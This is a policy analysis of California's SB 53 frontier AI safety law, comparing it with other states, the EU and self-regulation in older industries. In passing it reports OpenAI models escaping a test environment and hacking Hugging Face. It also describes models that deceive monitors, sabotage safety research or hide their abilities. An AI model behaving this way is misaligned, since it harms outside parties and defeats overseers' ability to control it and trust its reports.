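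SB 53's whistleblower clauses add more to existing practice. Companies may have had internal reporting channels, but the law specifies how one must work. Staff must be able to report anonymously, the company must update them every month on its investigation, and its officers and directors must see the reports every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a high standard for a civil case, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

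These protections cover fewer people than an earlier draft did. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described that draft as protecting both employees and contractors. The final chapter protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

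Fines for breaking a company's own framework were also new for every developer, and they may matter more than any of the new reports. Anthropic had to publish almost nothing new, but from January 2026 the state could fine it for breaking the framework it had published.

### A Seoul promise that the law left out

In one respect, SB 53 requires less than many companies had already promised. The Seoul signatories pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't bring its risks below their own threshold. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it reviews risks before a release, but the developer may still release the model if the review has a bad result. The state could object only if the company's own framework ruled out the release.

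The company could then change the framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, and a justification for it, within 30 days. Suppose a framework forbids releasing any model above a certain threshold, and a test on 1 March shows that a new model has crossed it. The company might remove the rule on 2 March, release the model on 3 March and publish the change on 1 April. The attorney general could argue that the published version still applied on the day of release, since the company must follow the same framework it publishes, but the law is unclear on this. Having to publish a justification does make it harder to weaken a framework quietly. When xAI dropped the specific thresholds in its draft framework after Grok 4 had exceeded some of them, it had no legal duty to explain why.

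Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) argues that no law yet requires a company's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. This is true of SB 53. A framework must contain protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document with no safeguards probably wouldn't qualify, but the law doesn't test whether the safeguards are good enough. The EU comes closer to requiring adequacy, because the AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks and its code tells signatories to proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

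The narrower approach has a serious case behind it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, says lawmakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early and may leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own safeguards, and it makes them disclose the evidence so that later laws can draw on it. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) praises the law for "preserving flexibility" in how developers implement safety measures.

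This defence is convincing for testing methods but weaker for the missing rule on releases. Legislators could have let each company choose its own threshold, as the Seoul text did, and still barred it from releasing a model that exceeded that threshold. Such a rule would also have fitted the claim that SB 53 codifies voluntary commitments, because the companies had already made this commitment.

### Which incidents count

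Critics, including Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, have also attacked the law's short list of reportable incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to the hack and that Wiener called this a mistake. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack.

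The gap comes from the four definitions. If a model breaks into another company's systems, injures nobody and causes far less than $1 billion in damage, the developer has to report it only if the model also deceived the developer in the way the fourth definition describes. Similarly, if a rival or a foreign government copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt.

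A short list of reportable incidents has advantages. The Office of Emergency Services must review every report from developers, so a large number of minor reports could distract it from the serious ones. Clear harms such as death and injury are also easier to identify than a vague "near miss". But if the purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence for later laws, near misses are among the most useful incidents to report, because they are likely to be far more common than catastrophes. Developers could report them confidentially, as they do more serious incidents.

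### The audit requirement that legislators removed

Legislators added a requirement for independent audits to SB 53 in July 2025, according to CSIS, and later cut it. The California State Assembly (2025) listed the removal first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

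Under the final text, a large developer must still describe in its framework how it uses outside evaluators and state in its transparency reports how far they were involved. A developer that uses none can apparently comply by disclosing that.

An audit would have been a new duty for almost every company, since most published frameworks had earned no credit from SaferAI even for internal audits. Removing the requirement brought SB 53 closer to common practice but made it harder to enforce, because an auditor could have checked whether a company ran the tests it promised and pointed out promises too vague to check.

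The arguments against mandatory audits are mostly practical. Few organisations can assess a frontier model, and many of the people who do it are independent researchers. CSIS warns that also imposing duties and penalties on the evaluators, as Illinois has done, could discourage them from doing the work. A 2030 start date would have partly answered this objection by giving the market more than four years to grow.

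California has since moved towards AI audits. SB 813, a 2026 state law, creates a voluntary class of government-approved auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a register that anyone who audits AI systems must join. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

The state's own advisers want to go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) announced their recommendation that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards. Developers would have to accept independent testing during training, development and deployment, and report more kinds of incidents. The state could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. Most of this would need new legislation. The recommendations resemble parts of the vetoed SB 1047 and go well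 beyond what companies were doing voluntarily.

### The revenue line

SB 53's revenue threshold exempted Z.ai in 2025, and probably Mistral, neither of which has a safety framework. But lowering the threshold would not clearly have brought either company under the law, because neither is known to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

Among larger companies, IBM and Samsung had published only partial frameworks by the end of 2025, and Alibaba had published none. All three earn far more than $500 million a year, so if SB 53 doesn't cover them, it is because they haven't trained a model large enough to meet the computing threshold. The law's definitions don't exempt foreign companies, although California would find it hard to collect a fine from a company that does little business in the state.

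xAI sold relatively little AI in 2025, but it merged with the social network X that March, so X's revenue counts towards its total under the rule on affiliates.

A start-up that had raised $3 billion and spent most of it on one very large model might fall below the revenue threshold because it had no sales. It would be a frontier developer and would have to report incidents and publish basic facts, but it would not need a safety framework or face fines under the act. The legislature acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

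Anthropic has twice suggested closing this gap by counting a company's spending as well as its revenue. Its paper *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* gave example thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposed covering companies with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Under either version, the start-up's spending would bring it under the full rules. Spending is a better sign than revenue that a company is training powerful models.

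### The computing line after Anthropic's disclosure

The 10^26 threshold probably excludes more models than legislators expected. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

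SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the LessWrong forum, reports that Kaplan's figure also includes reinforcement learning. The two counts therefore seem comparable.

More efficient training can take a model below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so SB 53 applies to the model. If better methods let the developer reach the same capabilities with a fifth less computing, the total falls to 8.8 × 10^25. The law then doesn't treat the new model as a frontier model, even though it is just as dangerous.

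SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and sets no time limit. A company that trains even one such model therefore remains a frontier developer, even if it never releases the model and all its later models are smaller. It can, however, lose its status as a large developer, which depends on its revenue in the previous year.

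A company that remains a frontier developer doesn't have the same duties for every model, however. Its framework has to cover its frontier models. Developers must publish transparency reports only for new or substantially modified frontier models, and the law encourages but doesn't require them to report incidents involving smaller models. The whistleblower chapter is broader because it refers to "foundation models", a term with no computing threshold. It therefore also protects safety staff at a frontier developer who report a catastrophic danger from a smaller model.

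Anthropic treats itself as subject to SB 53. Kaplan wrote that "most" models fall below the threshold, so some may be above it. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, guessed that these include Mythos and Fable, the company's largest models. SB 53 apparently required no transparency report for the year's other Claude models, so Anthropic could have stopped publishing system cards for them without breaking that clause. This weakens the claim that the law prevents leading companies from abandoning the practice.

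Kaplan's disclosure also makes older counts of models above the threshold harder to correct. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three as of May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and concluded that SB 53 would cover only xAI and OpenAI. The newest of the three came out in July 2025, so the list probably missed later models. But adding every later, stronger model would be wrong, because Kaplan has shown that many are not above the threshold. The true number is not public. Even an accurate count of released models wouldn't show how many companies the law covers, because unreleased models and those still in training also count.

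Two other details in the CSIS comparison need correcting. It gives January 2027 as SB 53's start date, but the duties took effect in January 2026. State agencies' first annual reports are due by January 2027. It also describes the law as covering only developers above the revenue threshold, although smaller frontier developers have some duties.

California could revise the threshold early, because its Department of Technology's first annual recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The factors listed on the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page include whether outsiders can verify that a model or developer is covered, and whether a company can know before training that the law will apply. The computing threshold does badly on the first factor, because outsiders had overestimated the figures for Claude and could learn of the error only from Anthropic. It does better on the second.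 A threshold based on capabilities would have the opposite strengths, since outsiders can test a released model but nobody can be sure of its abilities before training.

Anthropic's June proposal would lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations. That would probably bring many of the smaller Claude models under the rules, but further progress in training methods could eventually make the new threshold too high as well.

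### Did lighter bills pass and stricter ones fail?

CSIS compared six state bills with the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine include a safety framework, risk assessment, measures to reduce risk and some form of publication. The more demanding provisions tended to disappear as the state bills advanced, as happened in California's legislature.

New York's RAISE Act lost the most during revision. Its early versions would have required outside evaluations, protected whistleblowers and stopped developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk, but none of these provisions survived. None of the newer bills requires developers to be able to shut down a model completely, which was one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047. CSIS suggests that California's SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards it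 once it had become a benchmark.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker than a comparison of nine frameworks suggests, because only the six state bills could pass or fail in an American legislature. Three became law, in California, New York and Illinois, and two were still pending in Michigan and Massachusetts when CSIS finished its analysis in June 2026. Only SB 1047 had failed, and the governor vetoed it after both chambers had passed it. The provisions that legislators removed from bills that later passed are better evidence, because they show what supporters gave up to get a law.

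Illinois is an exception, because it kept the outside audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. The usual explanation, that lawmakers could pass only what companies already did, is therefore too strong, at least for a state with less of the industry.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws together because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The laws still differ in ways that could change what a company has to do.

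| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Outside evaluation | Disclose whether used | Disclose whether used | Annual audits from 2028 | Normally required by the code |
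| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, mainly through a separate EU law |
| Scale of harm | More than 50 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Includes harm to a single person |

A company covered by several laws has to meet the strictest deadline. Suppose a large developer discovers on 1 June 2027 that one of its models has deceived its monitors, and the incident qualifies for reporting in all three states. California and Illinois would give the developer until 16 June, but New York would require a report by 4 June. Once the developer has written that report, sending a version to the other states takes little extra work. New York's shorter deadline, which takes effect in January 2027, may therefore become the standard in practice for the whole country. But a report written within three days may have to leave out the cause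 of the incident.

From 2028, Illinois's audits could supply part of the checking that California removed, provided that the findings reach the public or other regulators. An auditor who examines how a company follows its framework for Illinois will review much the same document that the company published for California. If the auditor finds a broken promise, California's attorney general could use the finding as a reason to investigate.

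Europe's rules are broader than any of the three state laws. The code adds risks such as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, and it requires signatories to report much smaller harms. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Hugging Face hack fell outside California's definitions but is much closer to what Europe's five-day category covers.

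The EU also covers more models. By the estimates that CSIS used, about fifteen models fell between 10^25 and 10^26 operations in May 2026, and three were above 10^26. The EU's AI Office can also designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk.

SB 53 requires more than the EU code in one area, public disclosure. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and its whole framework, apart from justified redactions. Under the EU code, most of this material goes to the AI Office instead, so Mistral can comply without publishing the framework it promised at Seoul. SB 53 would require Mistral to publish it if the law covered the company.

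## Studies of voluntary codes and mandatory disclosure in other industries

Comparing SB 53 with what companies already did roughly shows what the law adds on paper, but not whether it makes anyone safer. The law has applied for less than a year, and the catastrophes it is meant to prevent are too rare to use for measuring its effect. The evidence from older industries is better, because researchers could measure pollution, accidents or hygiene under voluntary and compulsory rules.

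### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of six codes containing over 100 management practices, and made participation a condition of membership.

The codes set out how companies should organise their work but did not limit how much they could pollute. As King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), a company could meet the demand for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by designing a cleaner production process or by using less office paper. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment that no outsider had to check, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes. One of its board members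 called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI safety frameworks are similar in that each company sets its own thresholds.

Since 1987, American plants have had to report their emissions of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used ten years of these reports from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for a plant of its size and type. In 1990, 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care.

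Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so most members could probably point to progress, but there was no sign that members improved faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in a simple statistical model, but the difference was not significant in a stricter one, which in effect compared each company with its own record before it joined or after it left. The stricter test is weak because few companies changed membership status. Non-members also began to improve faster after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards them. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss a benefit of the programme.

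The same caution applies to the association's recent figures. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) that members have cut the intensity of their sulphur oxide emissions by 39% since 2017. That would be evidence for the programme only if non-members had made smaller cuts.

### Why heavy polluters joined

Large companies such as DuPont had so much to lose from the industry's bad name that joining benefited them even if others did nothing. But companies that polluted more than was normal for their size and type were also more likely to belong. King and Lenox argue that membership protected these companies if they had an accident, because they could say they had followed accepted practice and outsiders could not easily tell which members had made an effort. The association did not punish inaction, so a member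 could get this protection while doing little.

The data showed no sign that heavy polluters in the programme improved faster than similar companies outside it. This is evidence against the more charitable explanation that they joined because they had the most to learn from the association's workshops.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of joining the programme from differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They looked for influences that would push a company to join without directly changing pollution at the plant under study. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Pressure from regulators in New Jersey might make Dow more willing to join, which would bring its Louisiana plants into the programme, but the pressure would not directly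 cause Dow to clean up in Louisiana. The method fails if cleaner technology spreads easily between a company's plants.

Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline. The size of the effect is doubtful, because an earlier draft, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found increases of 7–9% in only some versions of the model. Neither the draft nor the later paper found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

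The same two economists got the opposite result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a fall of only 0.66 per 100 plants. An explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. That may be why members acted on the safety advice and neglected the advice on pollution, though neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, voluntary AI commitments should work best against dangers to the developer, such as the theft of model weights, and worst against harm to people outside the company.

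### What certification changed

The association announced outside certification in 2002 and launched it in 2005. Accredited auditors had to visit members' headquarters and plants, and every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, an early draft of a study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), reports that the auditors certified companies for having a management system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. The certificate did not require any particular level of emissions.

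Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in the published version of their study, compared 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found no significant effect on accidents either.

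Andrew King himself gives a more hopeful account in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He credits the industry with changing the programme's leadership, bringing in outside verification and designing a way to discipline members. He also cites newer research suggesting that these reforms helped, but it appeared in 2005, the year certification began, so it cannot show what certification achieved. Audits may work better in other programmes. Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, cut pollution more than uncertified ones.

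Laws and regulations covered 13% of the original code's activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, according to figures that Vidovic and colleagues cite. Companies began to distance themselves from the programme because following it no longer set them apart. The association responded by making the programme more demanding. The leaders therefore went beyond the legal minimum, although the certification they added had little measurable effect.

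These results are evidence against relying on pledges alone, and they give some support to binding laggards. *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, suggests that the willing majority's compliance may ultimately depend on forcing the free-riding minority to follow the code too. The certification results are also a warning about what to enforce for AI, because an auditor who confirms only that a developer has a safety framework and follows it could miss whether harm is going down, as the chemical auditors did.

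As in the chemical industry, a disaster at one AI company would damage every company's reputation. But there are only a dozen or so frontier developers, and they can watch one another more closely than 1,500 chemical companies could. The biggest difference is in measurement. Researchers could expose Responsible Care's poor results only because federal law made every large plant report its emissions in pounds, whether or not it had joined the program. SB 53's transparency reports are also public, but they contain no measure as easy to compare across companies as pounds of emissions.

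### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant hygiene is closer to the chemical emissions data than to AI, because a public inspector scores every restaurant. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection results. From January 1998 every inspected restaurant received a card for its window, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Below 70, the card showed the score instead of a letter.

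Each city in the county could decide whether to make restaurants display the card. In cities that had not yet done so, inspectors still issued the card, but restaurants could choose not to display it. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compares the two rules using inspection scores and quarterly sales for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. The table gives the paper's estimates of the change from the period before the cards.

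| Outcome | Display compulsory | Display voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Average inspection score | +4.4 points | +3.25 points |
| Revenue with an A | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Revenue with a B | +0.7% | No significant difference from an A |
| Revenue with a C | −1% | No significant difference from an A |

Before restaurants had to display hygiene grade cards, their revenue did not change with their hygiene scores. Once display was compulsory, customers evidently took hygiene into account, because an A raised revenue by about five percentage points more than a B did.

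In cities where display was voluntary, restaurants could hide poor grades, and those with a B or C did not earn significantly less than those with an A. By Grossman's and Milgrom's reasoning, customers should have taken a missing card as a sign of a poor grade. Jin and Leslie think they didn't partly because news coverage had stressed that display was compulsory, so customers who saw no card probably assumed that the inspector had not come yet. An AI company that releases a model without a system card may similarly benefit if people assume the card is merely late.

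Scores nevertheless rose almost as much under the voluntary rule. This may mean that a standard, trustworthy format is enough and compulsion adds little. But most cities adopted the compulsory rule within the year, and restaurants may have cleaned up because they expected it. Jin and Leslie therefore did not treat the result as strong evidence for or against voluntary disclosure. The same doubt applies to AI safety frameworks that companies published when legislation was already expected.

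### The disputed fall in food poisoning

After the cards arrived, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest A. Jin and Leslie concluded that inspectors were probably overlooking a violation or two to spare restaurants a B, so higher scores did not prove that kitchens were cleaner. Their best evidence that hygiene had improved was that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% under the compulsory rule and 13% under the voluntary one. This became one of the most cited results in favour of disclosure laws.

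The finding that restaurant hygiene grading reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles has not held up. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history just before the original study period. Admissions in Los Angeles were already falling from a peak in 1994. Ho and colleagues also found the same "effect" when they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading rules.

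In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles had declined relative to central and northern California, but accepted that the decline was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the benefits of the Los Angeles rule might have spread to nearby counties. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered that San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York, and that admissions fell everywhere at once, before inspectors could have reached most restaurants. They traced much of the outbreak to a single large egg ranch, which better explains a fall across the whole region.

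Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those still stand. Compulsory display changed what customers bought and what inspectors recorded. It is unknown whether it made fewer people ill, even though the industry has over 20,000 businesses, regular inspections and a harm that hospitals can count.

AI developers lack most of the conditions that made restaurant grade cards work. No public inspector grades their models, and a safety framework is much harder to read than a letter grade in a restaurant window. Diners can also protect themselves by avoiding a dirty restaurant, but customers who avoid a careless AI developer are still exposed to any catastrophe it causes. Phillip Leslie warned against applying the lesson everywhere, telling Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that health insurers given report cards might change their behaviour to earn the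 best grade even where the criteria did not suit them. AI developers could likewise train models to do well on the particular tests that count towards a standard safety score.

### The nuclear operators' institute

Peer pressure has a better record in nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by Joseph Rees, studies the institute. The title describes the operators' position, since another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against them all.

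The institute inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff on loan from other operators. It grades the plant and keeps the results from the public, but in the period Rees studied, it showed the grades to the chief executives at a yearly meeting. The head of a badly run company therefore had to sit among peers who knew that company was endangering theirs. Operators also had to belong to the institute to get coverage from the industry's mutual insurer.

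The institute could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

Peer pressure helped reform the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but only after the regulator had made the consequences of resisting clear. The institute repeatedly criticised the plant's management in the 1980s without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the company a scathing assessment that blamed its leadership, and senior executives soon left.

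The institute's effect is harder to measure than Responsible Care's. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is common in concentrated industries. The case for the institute therefore rests mainly on Rees's account of how it worked and on the industry's improving safety record, but the NRC was tightening its rules at the same time, which could also explain the improvement.

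AI resembles the nuclear industry in that there are few companies, a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all, and a rival's engineers are among the few people able to judge a company's precautions. The White House accord of September 2026 relies on a similar idea, but it lacks the backing of an agency with the NRC's general power to shut down a member's operations.

The other large difference is competition. Most nuclear operators of the 1980s were local monopolies that could recover much of their safety spending through regulated electricity prices. A careful operator did not lose customers to a careless one, so the pressure that ends the practice in the five-company model was weak. AI developers compete for the same customers and might also refuse to let a rival's engineers inspect their unreleased models. Safety is also harder to measure in AI, which has no agreed equivalent to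 the regular count of minor failures that emergency shutdowns provide for reactors.

### The T.J. Hooper and the limits of common practice

Courts can also hold laggards liable, and American courts do not have to accept an industry's common practice as the standard of care. The leading case began in March 1928, when the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast from Virginia. A gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs that received radio forecasts of strong winds had taken shelter, but the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had no working radio receivers.

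The trial judge held the tugs' owner liable partly because he thought that carrying a receiver was already almost universal among tugs. In 1932 the federal appeals court reached the same result for a different reason. Judge Learned Hand found no such general practice, since only one company supplied its tugs with receivers. He held that this did not excuse the others, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. A receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and a tug with a string of barges was especially vulnerable to bad weather. In Hand's view, common practice is usually good evidence of reasonable care, but the courts ultimately decide what care is required.

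The two judges read the same record and disagreed about what common practice was. Common practice in AI is also hard to establish, because it depends on which companies are counted. The count matters less under Hand's approach, because a developer that skips a cheap, effective and obviously needed precaution could be negligent even if most of its competitors skip it too.

A company could therefore comply with SB 53 and still lose a negligence case. Hand dealt with a similar point, because a federal statute already required radios on certain ships. He set the statute aside because it covered transmitters for calling for help, not receivers for weather reports. A court could likewise find that a law about publishing safety documents does not settle which safeguards a developer should have used.

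The principle could apply to AI, but the facts would be harder to prove. The loss of the barges was obvious, and it was fairly clear that a forecast would have kept the tugs in harbour. A person harmed by an AI-assisted attack would have to show that a particular safeguard was available, that it would probably have worked, and that the developer should be liable as well as the attacker. Experts still disagree about how well many AI safeguards work, so a judge would find few precautions as clearly justified as a cheap radio. Courts also act after the loss, and while the owner of a sunken barge could recover its value, no AI developer could pay for the worst catastrophes that SB 53 addresses.

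## What companies and regulators have done since the laws applied

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and on 2 August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. By early December, several companies had rewritten their safety frameworks, California had sued one developer, and the Commission was reportedly preparing to investigate two. The main targets were OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that score highest on most measures of safety practice.

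### Meta and xAI

In April 2026 Meta replaced its first safety framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which also covers the risk of losing control of a model. Meta also began publishing Safety and Preparedness Reports, which describe its tests in more detail than its earlier model documentation did.

Meta released its new framework three months after SB 53 took effect, alongside Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI division. The timing suggests that the launch mattered at least as much as the law. Supporters of SB 53 could still cite the framework as an example of the law making a lagging company catch up, since the law counts a model's escape from human control as a catastrophic risk.

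xAI became more punctual before SB 53 was law. It had published the model card for Grok 4 about six weeks after the model's release in July 2025. Grok 4 Fast, released that September, and Grok 4.1, released in November, both had cards on the day of release. The first of these came ten days before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Criticism over Grok 4, or xAI's signature of the EU code's safety chapter in July, is therefore a likelier cause than a Californian fine.

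The content of xAI's safety work improved less. In mid-2026, with SB 53 already in force, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found large gaps in its testing, for which the law sets no minimum. xAI also sued California in December 2025 over a separate law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

### The weakened pause pledges

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its safety measures were inadequate for a model's capabilities. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if less careful competitors carried on. Under the new version, it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new version also added regular public risk reports and a published list of safety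 goals.

SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from removing the pledge, because the pledge was in its voluntary policy. Anthropic says its separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Even if the pledge had been in that framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the change with a justification.

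Anthropic had predicted that the law would stop companies from abandoning commitments quietly, and it made its own change publicly. The law had codified the practice of publishing a framework and test results, so Anthropic had to continue doing so, but the law did not cover the company's promise to stop.

Axios reported similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, at least two of which began before Newsom signed SB 53. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, on conditions that included announcing the change publicly. Since February 2025, Google DeepMind's framework has described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good if only one company adopts them.

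The law therefore allowed Anthropic to drop its pause pledge, but there is little evidence that it encouraged the company to do so. The pledge was outside the document that Anthropic could be fined for violating, so removing it did little to reduce the company's legal risk, except perhaps under the ban on misleading statements.

Anthropic's stated reason is close to what happens in the five-company model. SB 53 left out the Seoul rule on releases, which would have reduced the pressure from less careful rivals if it had bound every large developer.

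A company with a weaker pledge may still pause. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI suspended some internal work on a model called Astra in August until it had stronger security controls. The model had reached a threshold at which OpenAI thought it could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. But the decision came weeks after an embarrassing failure, and outsiders had no way to require it.

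### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had checked the Seoul promises, made the first prominent allegation that a company had broken SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Its complaint was about OpenAI's newly released coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which chief executive Sam Altman called the first to reach the "High" cybersecurity threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework. The group argued that the framework required extra safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

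OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report.

OpenAI and its critics disagreed about both the wording and the facts. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, had read the documents and said the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and relied on substitute tests and its internal experts' judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

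The case shows how hard it can be to enforce a promise that a company wrote itself. If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, an unclear sentence would have spared the company a burdensome precaution. If the court rejected it, other developers would have a reason to write vaguer frameworks, unless the court also interpreted ambiguous wording against the company. A regulator could help by asking for clarification before a release, but SB 53 does not assign any agency to approve frameworks.

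The attorney general's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December it had announced no case over the model. The absence of a case is weak evidence that OpenAI complied, since prosecutors may decline cases that are hard to prove. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the law required very little. He summarised the duty as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about following it.

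### California's suit against OpenAI

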